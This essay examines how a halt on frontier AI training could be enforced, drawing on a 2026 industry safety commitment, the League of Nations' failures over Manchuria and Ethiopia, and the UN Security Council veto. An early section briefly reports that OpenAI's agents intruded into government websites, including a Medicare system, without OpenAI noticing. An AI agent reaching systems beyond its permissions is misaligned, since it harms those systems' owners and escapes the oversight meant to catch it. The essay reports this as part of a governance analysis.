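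The companies also promised to meet regularly to update their standards. The signatories added that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. The reports go only to the company's own board, and Görgen notes that no public authority receives them or can impose a penalty. The commitment sets no limit on compute or capability and names no finding that would oblige a company to stop training. Developers in China and elsewhere are not part of it. Trump suggested that about ten people might oversee it, but gave them no defined powers. He also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, although the agreement relies on outside auditors.

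Supporters can reasonably say that the Joint Commitment took effect at once and that companies understand their systems better than officials do. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg each called it a start. But Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to.

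OpenAI's recent record shows how a company can fail to check itself. According to Görgen, OpenAI did not notice its agents' intrusions into the American government websites, and researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them. OpenAI learned of the Medicare break-in in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and then left it off its published list of incidents. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, employees had warned managers that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests, and were told that testing had to keep up with the release schedule.

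The third layer could be an improvement, since an outside auditor might have caught the intrusions sooner. An auditor would help less with the employees' warning, because people inside the company had already seen the problem and their managers had a product to release. A board committee could overrule those managers, but it too would have to decide whether to delay its own company's product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning a joint standards body for early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would define how companies report incidents, and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the companies would have to create it without the government.

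## Will great powers obey? The League of Nations, 1920 to 1946

The United States refuses to accept any international authority over AI. But even a great power that accepts an international authority may later ignore it. The League of Nations ruled against Japan in 1933 and Italy in 1935. Both were founding members with permanent seats on its Council, and both continued their conquests.

The League began work in January 1920. It was supposed to prevent war through collective security, under which all members promised to act together against any state that broke the peace. Like a stop-only regulator, it could investigate and pass judgment, but it had no forces of its own and relied on its members to act.

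### What the members had promised

In Article 10 of the League's founding treaty, the Covenant, members promised to respect one another's territory and independence and to protect them from outside attack. According to Sharp (2013), when President Woodrow Wilson insisted on this article, the British delegate Robert Cecil asked, "Yes, but do any of us mean it?"

Under Article 5, decisions ordinarily needed the agreement of every member present. A majority could settle questions of procedure, including whether to appoint a committee of inquiry. A state without a Council seat could sit and vote there when a matter specially affected it. An accused state therefore had a vote on the Council unless another article took it away. The table follows the text in *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, an annotated edition from the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

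| Article | What the League could do | Did the accused state's vote count? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Advise members how to protect a victim of aggression | Yes |
| 11 | Take any "wise and effectual" action over a war or threat of war | Yes |
| 15 | Report on a dispute and recommend terms | No |
| 16 | Cut off trade and finance with a member that went to war in breach of the Covenant | Each member decided for itself whether to act |

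Article 15 let either side move a dispute from the Council to the Assembly, where every member had a vote. An Assembly report needed the support of all the Council's members and a majority of the other members, not counting the parties to the dispute. But even a unanimous report only recommended terms, and members had not promised to punish a state that refused them. They had promised not to go to war with a state that complied.

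Article 16 provided for punishment only if a state resorted to war. Wilson's first draft would have automatically put every member at war with the offender. His Secretary of State, Robert Lansing, pointed out that only Congress could declare war for the United States. In the final text, the offence counted as an act of war against all members, but each could choose whether to fight. The Council could recommend military contributions but not require them.

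The trade ban looked automatic until October 1921, when the Assembly adopted guidelines for using it. The guidelines, printed in *Economic Sanctions* (1935) in New Zealand's *Evening Post*, left each government to judge whether a breach had occurred. The Council could give an opinion, recommend a starting date and propose a joint plan. Members would begin with limited economic pressure and increase it if necessary.

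These guidelines let any government decline to impose sanctions, but no single government could stop the others from imposing them. Each government decided for itself, so there was no collective decision for an accused state to veto.

### Rulings that weaker states accepted

The League settled several disputes between smaller countries. In one of them, Sweden and Finland both claimed the Åland Islands, whose people spoke Swedish and wanted to join Sweden. The League left the islands with Finland as a self-governing province, and Sweden accepted the decision.

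In October 1925 Greek troops invaded Bulgaria after a shooting on the border. The Council gave Greece 24 hours to order its troops to withdraw, and they left within days. Greece later paid compensation. Britain, France and Italy all supported the Council's demand, and Greece could not have resisted them.

Two years earlier, Greece had been the country invaded. After gunmen killed an Italian general on Greek soil, Italy bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu. Greece appealed to the League, but Italy's leader, Benito Mussolini, denied that the League had any say. Sharp writes that Britain and France protected Italy from embarrassment by turning to the Conference of Ambassadors, a committee of the wartime Allies. Italy left the island, but Greece had to pay it 50 million lire, just as Greece had to pay two years later when it was the invader.

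Weaker states didn't always obey either. In 1932 armed men from Peru seized Leticia, a Colombian port on the Amazon. Peru rejected the Council's report in March 1933 but accepted its recommendations in May, after an assassin killed the Peruvian president and a new government took over. Peruvian troops then left, and a League commission took charge of the town, according to the League of Nations' *The League from Year to Year (1933)*. Paraguay, by contrast, rejected the terms the Assembly proposed for ending its war with Bolivia and gave notice that it would leave the League. The League of Nations' *The League from Year to Year (1935)* (1936) credits mediation by the neighbouring countries and the United States with stopping the fighting.

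The Nordic review Le Nord (1939) wrote that the League's power had worked only on small nations. The Greek case suggests why. The Council's order worked because the great powers agreed on it and Greece was not one of them.

### Manchuria, 1931 to 1933

On 18 September 1931, Japanese army officers acting without orders from Tokyo staged an explosion that slightly damaged a Japanese-run railway near Mukden, in the north-eastern Chinese region of Manchuria. They blamed Chinese saboteurs, and Japanese troops captured Mukden and went on to occupy the region. *Peace or sovereignty?* (Myrup, 2026) describes how each country used the League's Covenant to support its case. China relied on the articles protecting members' territory, while Japan compared its role to that of the European powers that governed former enemy colonies under League supervision.

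China appealed under Article 11, so Japan had a vote. On 24 October thirteen members of the Council voted for a resolution calling on Japan to withdraw its troops by 16 November. Only Japan voted against it, but the resolution had no legal force because the vote had to be unanimous.

In December the Council agreed unanimously to send a commission of inquiry led by a British peer, the Earl of Lytton. Japan had itself proposed an inquiry, which did not require its army to stop advancing. By the time the commission reached Manchuria the following April, Japan had set up a puppet state there, Manchukuo.

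China meanwhile invoked Article 15 and had the dispute moved to the Assembly, where neither party's vote would count towards unanimity. In March 1932 the Assembly resolved that members should not recognise changes made by force. Both China and Japan abstained. Britain's foreign secretary told Parliament that abstention counted as absence, so the resolution had the same effect as a unanimous one (Hansard (1932)).

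Lytton's report came out in October 1932. It rejected Japan's claim that its troops had acted in self-defence on the night of the explosion, and found that Manchukuo did not come from a genuine independence movement. It proposed self-government for Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty. Japan refused to negotiate on that basis.

The Assembly adopted its own report, based largely on Lytton's, on 24 February 1933. Time magazine gave the vote as 42 to 1, with Siam abstaining and 13 members absent or not voting. Japan cast the only vote against, which could no longer block the report. But the Assembly's president said that the recommendations lacked the executive force of an arbitrator's award. The Japanese delegation walked out while Japan's army was attacking the Chinese province of Jehol.

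The judgment had taken seventeen months. Members agreed not to recognise Manchukuo and set up a committee to follow events, which included a non-voting American representative. They imposed no trade sanctions. Sharp reports that the League did not apply Article 16 because Japan had not declared war. He considers the case inconclusive, since Japan had legitimate interests in Manchuria and China was in disorder.

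A host state accused of breaking an AI treaty could also exploit unclear facts. It might claim that its chips were running an existing model rather than training a new one, or that several smaller runs did not add up to a forbidden large one. Even with a fixed compute threshold, inspectors would need enough access to show that someone had crossed it.

### Ethiopia, 1935 and 1936

Italy's invasion of Ethiopia left much less doubt about who was responsible. After Italian and Ethiopian forces clashed at Walwal in December 1934, Ethiopia appealed to the League. Arbitrators spent months on the clash while Italy shipped troops and weapons to its East African colonies. In September 1935 Ethiopia accepted a settlement drafted by a Council committee, and Italy rejected it. Italian troops crossed the border on 3 October.

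Four days later, every member of the Council except Italy found that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. In the Assembly, fifty states agreed. Within weeks, a committee of member states proposed sanctions, which took effect on 18 November.

Britain led this effort reluctantly, according to Smith's study of British cabinet papers, *Great Britain and the Abyssinian Crisis, 1935-1936*. A general election was due, and the League was popular. In an unofficial national ballot that year, more than 9 million people supported economic measures against an aggressor. About 6.5 million supported military measures if necessary, and 2.3 million opposed them.

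The League's members stopped selling arms to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods. They also stopped exporting materials such as rubber, aluminium, iron ore and tin to Italy, but the ban did not cover oil, coal, pig iron or steel. TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who called the sanctions "comparatively mild".

The main pressure was supposed to come from the ban on Italian goods. Mulder's *The Economic Weapon* traces League sanctions to the Allied blockade of the First World War. Many people thought a blockade inhumane in peacetime because it could starve civilians. The alternative, according to the CIA's review of the book, was to stop buying a country's exports so that it ran out of the foreign currency it needed for imports. Italy was the first real test of this method.

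The sanctions did reduce Italy's trade. According to League figures in the *Manawatu Standard*'s *Sanctions Policy* (1936), 39 countries' purchases from Italy fell from about 17.6 million gold dollars in January 1935 to less than 10 million in January 1936. Britain's fell from 1,942,000 to 70,400. But Austria and Hungary had refused to take part, and Germany, which no longer cooperated with the League, sold Italy about 50% more in December 1935 than a year before.

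The countries applying sanctions also lost business. The Poverty Bay Herald's *Effects of Sanctions* (1936) reported that their exports to Italy fell by 44% on average. British exports to Italy from December 1935 to June 1936 were £482,000, down 92% from £6,181,000 in the same months a year earlier. The minister who gave Parliament these figures warned that Italian import restrictions and payment problems had begun to reduce the trade before the sanctions (Hansard, 1936). Italy had adopted import licences, quotas and currency controls in 1934. *League sanctions and foreign trade restrictions in Italy* (Welk, 1937) explains that the government then used these controls to retaliate and limit the damage.

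### The oil sanction and the Suez Canal

Italy produced very little oil, and its army in Ethiopia depended on trucks, tanks and aircraft. According to the memoirs of Adolf Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini told Hitler in 1938 that an oil sanction would have forced him to retreat within a week.

League members discussed adding oil, coal, pig iron and steel to the list on 2 November 1935, but put off a decision. Before they returned to the question, Britain and France, which were leading the sanctions, tried to buy Italy off. On 8 December, less than three weeks after the sanctions began, the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, agreed on a plan to reward Italy's invasion with large parts of Ethiopia and economic control of much of the rest. Ethiopia would get a strip of land leading to the sea. French newspapers published the plan almost at once,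 and the British public was so angry that Hoare resigned on 18 December.

Ristuccia traces the oil proposal in *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*. The League dropped the wider list in January 1936 because it doubted that the additions would work. In February its experts estimated that a universal oil embargo would take three to three and a half months to become fully effective. If the League's members acted alone, oil would only become harder to get and more expensive for Italy, unless the United States limited its sales to the level before 1935. Hoare's successor, Anthony Eden, proposed an oil sanction again on 2 March, but opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked it. Five days later Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which gave both governments another reason to want Italy's friendship.

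Britain could have closed the Suez Canal, which Italian ships used to reach East Africa, but the canal stayed open. An 1888 convention guaranteed passage to ships of all countries, even in war, and closing the canal would probably have meant fighting Italy.

Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital, Addis Ababa, on 5 May 1936. On 30 June the exiled emperor, Haile Selassie, asked the Assembly what the great powers intended to do for the small states they had promised to protect. On 4 July the Assembly voted 44 to 1, with Ethiopia against, for a resolution that led to the end of sanctions on 15 July.

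### Why the League failed

The voting rules explain part of the delay over Manchuria. If Article 11 had excluded the disputing parties' votes, the Council could have made a binding demand in October 1931, five weeks after the explosion. France proposed this change in 1936, but its prime minister, Léon Blum, blamed the League's defeats on disloyal governments rather than on the Covenant. The two cases support him. Japan ignored a judgment it could not block. The League found against Italy in four days and applied sanctions, but Italy still won.

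Missing members did more damage. The US Senate had refused to approve the treaty containing the Covenant, so the League began without the country that had proposed it. British governments feared that their navy might have to stop American ships trading with a blockaded country. Canada worried about similar clashes with the United States and tried four times to remove or weaken Article 10.

America's absence mattered especially for oil. *Collective failure* (Strang, 2024) explains that the United States produced two-thirds of the world's supply and that its neutrality law did not let President Franklin Roosevelt impose an embargo. American oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold.

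Historians disagree about whether an oil embargo could have saved Ethiopia. In a working paper, Ristuccia concludes that an embargo on crude oil would have failed without American help, and that Italy already had enough troops and supplies in place to win. His published article, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2006), finds that Italy was vulnerable if the embargo also covered the heavy residues from refining. This strengthens the case for the embargo, but the League's experts had warned that members acting alone could not cut off refined products either.

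But the United States had no part in the decision about the canal. Britain and France had agreed with Italy at Stresa in April 1935 to oppose German expansion, and they wanted to keep Italy on their side. Strang finds that no country was willing to risk war with Italy to defend Ethiopia. The British trade figures show that governments would accept real economic losses, but they stopped short of measures that might lead to fighting or drive away an ally they thought they needed.

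Unwillingness to bear those larger costs is the best explanation, and America's absence raised them. The sanctions may also have needed more time. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, Mulder thinks League sanctions were stronger than most historians have allowed. Strang estimates that the boycott would have taken about a year to exhaust Italy's foreign currency, but Addis Ababa fell less than six months after the boycott began.

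The League also did much besides trying to stop wars. "Back to the League of Nations", an essay by the historian Susan Pedersen, reviews research on its protection of minorities and its supervision of former German and Ottoman territories (Legal History Blog (2007)). Japan stopped attending the Council and Assembly in 1933, but its delegates kept working in the League's other bodies on matters such as health and drug control. A great power may therefore cooperate with an organisation on technical questions while defying it over something it considers vital. Shared tests for AI models might survive a quarrel that ended any agreement to stop training such models.

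### Leaving to escape the rules

The Covenant let a member leave after two years' notice if it had met all its obligations. Japan gave notice on 27 March 1933, a month after the Assembly condemned it. Germany gave notice that October, after walking out of a disarmament conference. Italy announced its immediate withdrawal in December 1937. It kept paying its dues for the next two years but took no part in the League's work. The Office of the Historian concludes that all three left to free themselves from the Covenant's obligations.

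Seventeen states withdrew in all. In December 1939 the League expelled the Soviet Union for invading Finland, leaving Britain and France as the only great powers among its members. The Soviet Union continued the war and took Finnish territory in the peace settlement of March 1940. The League formally dissolved in April 1946.

The League required two years' notice of withdrawal, eight times as long as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires and twice as long as MIRI's draft AI treaty would. The notice period made little difference, because Japan and Germany stopped cooperating politically as soon as they gave notice, and nobody used the two years to change their behaviour. MIRI's rule that a departing state must give up its large chip clusters would be much more useful if the clusters were already in another country or had controls that other members could operate.

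The fear that a member will leave can also weaken enforcement while it is still a member. Britain and France held back from enforcing the rules against Italy partly because they feared it would side with Germany. Members of an AI treaty might likewise overlook a violation by the United States or China to keep that country in the agreement, where inspectors would at least have some access.

### A finding against a host state

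An international AI regulator should not let an accused state vote on its own case. The League reached a judgment much faster when the accused could not block it. A clear finding gives other governments a common basis for action, though they would still have to stop a country that wanted to continue despite the finding.

Anyone enforcing AI rules would have less time than the League had with Italy, because a large cluster can finish a forbidden training run within weeks. A trade boycott would be too slow to stop a run already under way. Refusing to sell the country more chips wouldn't stop the run either, because the country would be using chips it already had, much as Italy had moved its army and supplies to Africa before the League acted.

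Chip controls would also depend on who broke the rules. The United States and its allies could withhold advanced chips and the machines for making them from China. If the United States broke the rules, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cut off a country they rely on for military protection. Britain and France faced a similar conflict over Italy and put their own security first.

Supporters of a halt can reply that fear of superintelligence would give governments a stronger motive than they had over Ethiopia, whose conquest didn't threaten lives in London or Paris, and that they might then accept sacrifices they refused in 1935. But governments would have to be convinced of the danger before the training run finished, and be willing to confront a nuclear-armed state. Otherwise the host state could still finish training its model, even if the regulator proved the violation, excluded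 that state from the vote and won the support of almost every other country.

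## The veto: what the UN Security Council could and could not do

The League of Nations could find against a great power, but its members decided for themselves whether to act. The governments that founded the United Nations in 1945 gave its Security Council the power to issue orders that every member must obey. They also let each of five countries block any such order, including one against itself. As a result, the Council can do more to a weak state than the League could, but less to a strong one.

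### Stronger powers than the League's

The UN's founding treaty is the Charter, whose text the United Nations publishes in full. Under Article 25, members agree to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. No parliament has to ratify a decision first. Under Article 39, the Council judges for everyone whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then take several kinds of measure:

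- Under Article 40, it can call on the parties to take provisional steps, such as a ceasefire, while it decides what to do.
- Under Article 41, it can have members cut off trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations.
- Under Article 42, it can use armed force if it thinks those measures would not be enough.

The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace. In 2014 the Council applied the phrase to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, so it could presumably apply it to an AI training run. Article 2 bars the UN from intervening in countries' domestic affairs but makes an exception for enforcement measures, so a government would have no good legal argument that its data centres were exempt as a domestic matter. Security Council Report (2026), an independent research organisation in New York, describes AI as increasingly relevant to the Council's work. On paper, the Council already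 has more power to order a halt than most proposed AI regulators would have.

The Security Council was also supposed to have troops. In Article 43, members promised to make armed forces available under agreements that the Council would negotiate "as soon as possible". The military chiefs of the five permanent members were to plan how to use them. According to *United States of America*, the transcript of a 1946 American speech to the General Assembly, four of the five made proposals at the beginning of April, and the Soviet Union first gave its views in September. The five never agreed on how much each should contribute or where the forces should be based, and the talks had broken down by 1948. No country has ever signed an Article 43 agreement, so when the Council wants to use force, it has to authorise willing governments to use their own troops.

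### Why five countries got a veto

Under Article 27, a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no vote against it from a permanent member, though a permanent member can abstain without blocking it. Procedural decisions need only nine votes, from any members. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on this formula at Yalta in February 1945.

The League's failures were much of the reason for the veto, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026). Any member of the League's Council could block action, so limiting that right to five countries looked like progress. The absence of the United States had also weakened the League, and a veto would give the great powers a reason to join and stay. The great powers also wanted to be able to stop military measures in which their own troops might have to fight.

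Smaller countries objected at the San Francisco conference that spring that the veto violated the equality of states and would fix the ranking of powers as it stood in 1945. Tom Connally, a US senator in the American delegation, told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they could also say they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy. The four sponsoring governments said in a joint statement that permanent members could not be expected to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred".

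The threat to stay out was probably genuine, at least for the United States. The Senate had kept the country out of the League partly because of Article 10 of the Covenant, but it approved the Charter, which included the veto, by 89 votes to 2.

The delegates also argued about whether the veto covered investigations. In *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), two Australian ministers reported that the British delegate Alexander Cadogan personally thought it did not. The next day, they reported that Moscow thought the veto covered even the discussion of a dispute. The American delegation's minutes, published by the US State Department, record that the Soviet Union gave way on discussion. But the joint statement called an investigation the start of a "chain of events" that might end in enforcement, so the five permanent members kept their veto over investigations. A majority of the League's Council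 could appoint a committee of inquiry, which the Security Council cannot do if a permanent member objects.

Changing the veto would need the consent of the five countries that hold it. Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. Two-thirds of all UN members, currently at least 129 of 193, must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

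The five permanent members sometimes give way on other changes. In December 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen, without taking away anyone's veto. Only one permanent member voted in favour, but all five later ratified the amendment, which came into force on 31 August 1965, according to the United Nations.

### Counting vetoes

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes against 265 proposals up to 7 April 2026. There are more vetoes than proposals because several members can veto the same proposal. China and Russia have since vetoed a draft resolution on Iran, and Russia has vetoed one on Western Sahara, which brings the totals to 323 vetoes and 267 proposals. The dates of the Western vetoes in the table come from the UN's list, Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*.

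| Permanent member | Vetoes, 1946 to October 2026 | Since 1990 | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 158 | 44 | 30 October 2026 |
| United States | 94 | 27 | 18 September 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 23 December 1989 |
| China | 23 | 20 | 17 September 2026 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 23 December 1989 |

Votes on UN membership somewhat inflate the Soviet total. Sievers and Daws (2025) point out in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* that 60 vetoes blocked countries from joining the UN, and 51 of those were Soviet. Some countries applied several times, and the Soviet Union vetoed them each time.

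Any count of vetoes also misses drafts that nobody put to a vote because a permanent member had threatened to block them. Diplomats call this the "pocket veto". Security Council Report lists Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the cases in which such threats prevented meaningful action, and notes that a written record usually exists only if somebody circulates a draft. In March 2003 the United States and its allies dropped a draft that would have cleared the way for war on Iraq, after France said it would vote against it. They invaded anyway, and France's threat isn't counted as a veto because the draft never came to a vote.

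A permanent member's vote against a draft also doesn't count as a veto if the draft would have failed without it, according to the British government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015). On 30 October 2026, a Russian draft to extend the UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara won three votes, with one against and eleven abstentions, so the United States didn't need its veto (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). Veto statistics can therefore leave out many drafts that a powerful country blocked with the help of its allies.

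### When the Council acted

When North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the Council called for a withdrawal the same day. Two days later it recommended that members help the South, and in July it asked them to put their forces under American command. The Soviet Union could have vetoed all of this but was boycotting the Council because the defeated Nationalist government still held China's seat. After the Soviet delegate returned in August, the Council could do little more about the war.

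In 1990 no permanent member wanted to protect Iraq. On 2 August, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council demanded that Iraq withdraw, and four days later it imposed a near-total trade embargo. Iraq stayed in Kuwait, and on 29 November the Council, with China abstaining, authorised members to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out by the end of February 1991. The embargo was much broader than the League's sanctions on Italy, and nearly every country joined it, but five months of it did not end the occupation.

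Resolution 1540 is a closer precedent for AI. In April 2004, after the exposure of a Pakistani scientist's smuggling network, the Council unanimously required every country to pass and enforce laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Countries didn't have to sign a treaty first. The Council could similarly require every government, including those that refuse to join an AI treaty, to ban unlicensed training runs above a compute threshold. But Resolution 1540 created only a committee to review countries' reports, with no inspectors and no automatic penalties. It was also easy for the permanent members to support because it restricted terrorists and smugglers without limiting the members' own weapons.

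### When it could not

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 resembled Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in the way that matters most under the Charter, since a large country attacked a smaller neighbour and then annexed territory. The Council's response was very different. On 25 February, the day after the invasion began, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that deplored its aggression. In September it vetoed another that condemned the votes it was organising in occupied regions.

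A permanent member can also use its veto to protect an ally. Since Syria's civil war began in 2011, Russia has vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria, and China joined it on ten of them. The United States vetoed six drafts on the war in Gaza between October 2023 and September 2025. In November 2025 the Council adopted a resolution on Gaza that the United States had drafted.

A veto can protect a state from some measures but not others. On 31 October 1977 Britain, France and the United States together vetoed three draft resolutions against South Africa, with which they had strong economic ties. Four days later the Council imposed a binding arms embargo on South Africa. That embargo and the measures against Southern Rhodesia were the only sanctions the Council imposed during the Cold War.

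### Closing an inspectorate by veto

The veto also ended the work of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which was set up to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. All fifteen Council members, including Russia, had voted to create it in August 2015. The UN ran it with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for some attacks and the Islamic State group for others.

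In April 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. On 24 October Russia vetoed a draft resolution to extend the investigators' mandate. Two days later the investigators issued their report on the attack, which blamed the Syrian government. Russia rejected their methods. It vetoed another extension on 16 November and one of only 30 days on 17 November, and the investigative mechanism closed.

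In June 2018, the members of the chemical weapons treaty voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW itself authority to identify attackers. No member could veto the decision. In 2020 the OPCW's new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation. The 2018 decision restored the ability to say who was responsible, but the OPCW can't order sanctions.

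A panel of experts had monitored UN sanctions on North Korea since 2009, mostly from outside the country, using shipping records, satellite images and information from governments. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, while thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Western governments had accused Russia of buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. The panel closed at the end of April.

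That October, the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The eleven governments can collect much of the same evidence as the UN panel did, but they are all on one side of the dispute, so Russia and China can dismiss their findings more easily than those of a panel they had helped to create.

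In September 2026 Russia and China ended a similar panel on Iran by vetoing its renewal. The draft won eleven votes, with two abstentions, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Russia argued that the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme had legally ended the previous October. Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every country, but there is no longer a panel of experts to report on violations.

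The mandates of all these bodies expired unless the Council voted to renew them, so a permanent member could close one by vetoing its renewal. The Western Sahara mission also lapsed in October 2026, after 35 years, when the Council rejected both drafts before it. An AI inspectorate would be much safer with a permanent mandate under its own treaty. If the Council created an inspectorate with no end date, the veto would help protect it, because closing it would take a new decision that any permanent member could block.

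### Ways round the veto

In November 1950, after the Soviet delegate had returned to the Security Council, the General Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution by 52 votes to 5. The resolution lets the Assembly take up a matter and recommend measures, including force, when a veto stops the Council from keeping the peace. Any nine members of the Council can call an emergency session of the Assembly, because the vote is procedural and the veto doesn't apply.

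Two crises in the autumn of 1956 show how much the General Assembly's influence depends on which countries support it. Britain and France vetoed calls to end the attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal. The Council sent the matter to the Assembly over their objections, and the Assembly called for a ceasefire and sent a peacekeeping force. British and French troops left before the end of the year, but the United States had also refused to support the falling pound until Britain withdrew. In the same week as the Suez vetoes, the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Hungary. The Assembly condemned the invasion, but no country was prepared to force the Soviet army out, and it stayed.

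The procedure can be fast. In 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine, five days after the Russian veto. It later recommended a register of war damage, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023. But the Assembly's recommendations aren't binding, and it has recommended force under this procedure only once, over Korea in 1951.

Since April 2022 the Assembly has also had to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Liechtenstein led the campaign for this rule, and Britain, France and the United States co-sponsored it. A member that casts a veto doesn't have to explain it at the meeting, but up to early 2026 every member that cast one chose to speak. The rule hasn't made vetoes rare, as members had vetoed 17 draft resolutions and three amendments between its adoption and September 2025, and they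 vetoed three more drafts in 2026.

The Assembly debated the Iran panel on 1 October 2026, the last day allowed and five days after the panel's mandate ran out. China blamed the dispute on American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and on American strikes against Iran. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said the new procedure "cannot substitute" for effective action by the Council (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). The procedure does make a government defend its veto in public, which may matter to one that cares about its reputation.

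Article 27 of the Charter also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but members mostly ignore this limit. Security Council Report cites eight cases in which members abstained for this reason between 1946 and 1951, but such abstentions have been extremely rare since 1960. The duty doesn't apply to votes on enforcement. A host state accused of breaking an AI treaty might have to abstain on a recommendation to negotiate, but could still vote against an order to stop.

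The Council's 2015 resolution on the Iran nuclear deal lifted earlier sanctions but provided that they would return 30 days after a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to stop them from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China deny that this was lawful. The experts' mandate had no such protection and still needed to be renewed.

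An AI agreement could copy the snapback rule used for Iran, so that chip sales to an accused country would stop unless the Council voted to let them continue. But Iran has no veto, and the permanent members would have to agree in advance that the rule could be applied to them too.

### An illegal training run in a permanent member's data centre

Suppose an AI treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP and refers violations to the Security Council. China and the United States have both joined. On the fifth day of a training run, inspectors in one of those countries find 100,000 H100 chips training a single model. At the rate used earlier for the H100, the run passed the limit within six hours and will reach 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, just over three weeks after it started.

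The inspectors refer their finding to the Council on the sixth day. The host state can't keep it off the agenda, because that is a procedural question. At the next day's meeting, the host says the chips are serving customers and the inspectors have misread the records. Another member proposes that the Council send its own experts to check, and the host vetoes the draft resolution.

On the ninth day the Council votes on an order to pause the run. Fourteen members support it, and the host vetoes that too. The host would also veto sanctions, so no one puts a draft imposing them to a vote.

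By the fourteenth day, the Assembly has held an emergency session and recommended by a large majority that the host stop training and that other countries stop selling it chips. But the training run already has the chips it needs, and it finishes on the twenty-fourth day. The developer copies the weights to other sites.

The other members could then try to punish the host, but the Charter gives them few ways to do so. The Assembly can expel a member only on the Council's recommendation, which the host could veto. Under Article 94, a country that wins a case at the International Court of Justice can ask the Council to enforce the judgment. In 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua, and that October the United States vetoed a draft resolution calling for compliance with the ruling.

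The Council would only have met and recorded its votes, but governments could still impose their own sanctions, or sabotage the data centre as MIRI's draft treaty would allow. Because of the inspectors, they would have better evidence and more public support for doing so.

### The same run in a country without a veto

If the same data centre is in a country that has no veto and no ally willing to use one for it, the Council can meet on the seventh day, declare the run a threat to the peace and order the government to stop it. Every UN member has to respect that decision, even if it never joined the AI treaty. If the government refuses, the Council can cut off the country's trade, banking and communications within days, as it did with much of Iraq's trade in 1990.

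Even then, the training run might finish. Sanctions imposed on the eleventh day would have less than two weeks to work. The Council took nearly four months to authorise force over Kuwait. Members could bomb the data centre sooner if they had agreed to in advance, but they would have to be very confident in the inspectors' finding. Once the run had finished, the Council could demand the weights, though a hidden copy would be hard to find.

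The government would probably stop the run before that, because it would expect to lose. Greece withdrew from Bulgaria in 1925 once all the great powers supported the League's demand, and a government facing a united Security Council would have at least as much reason to give way. So the Council could be quite effective at keeping smaller countries out of frontier AI. It might also deter a company from moving a forbidden project to a country with weak laws.

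But a country able to host 100,000 advanced chips is unlikely to lack allies. It would probably have bought the chips from an American or Chinese supplier, and the data centre might belong to a company from one of those countries. The supplier's government might prefer to settle the matter privately, or might want the model itself. The Council could then fail to act without a recorded veto.

### Does the veto prevent wars?

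Defenders of the veto say that it stops the Council from starting a war it can't win. Without it, a majority could order members to act against a nuclear-armed state, and they would have to fight that state or break their own treaty. The veto also stops one great power from using the Council to legitimise force against another power's friends. When China and Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the Strait of Hormuz in April 2026, Iran's ambassador said the draft would have provided "political and legal cover" for further unlawful acts by the countries attacking Iran, according to UN News' *Security Council* (2026).

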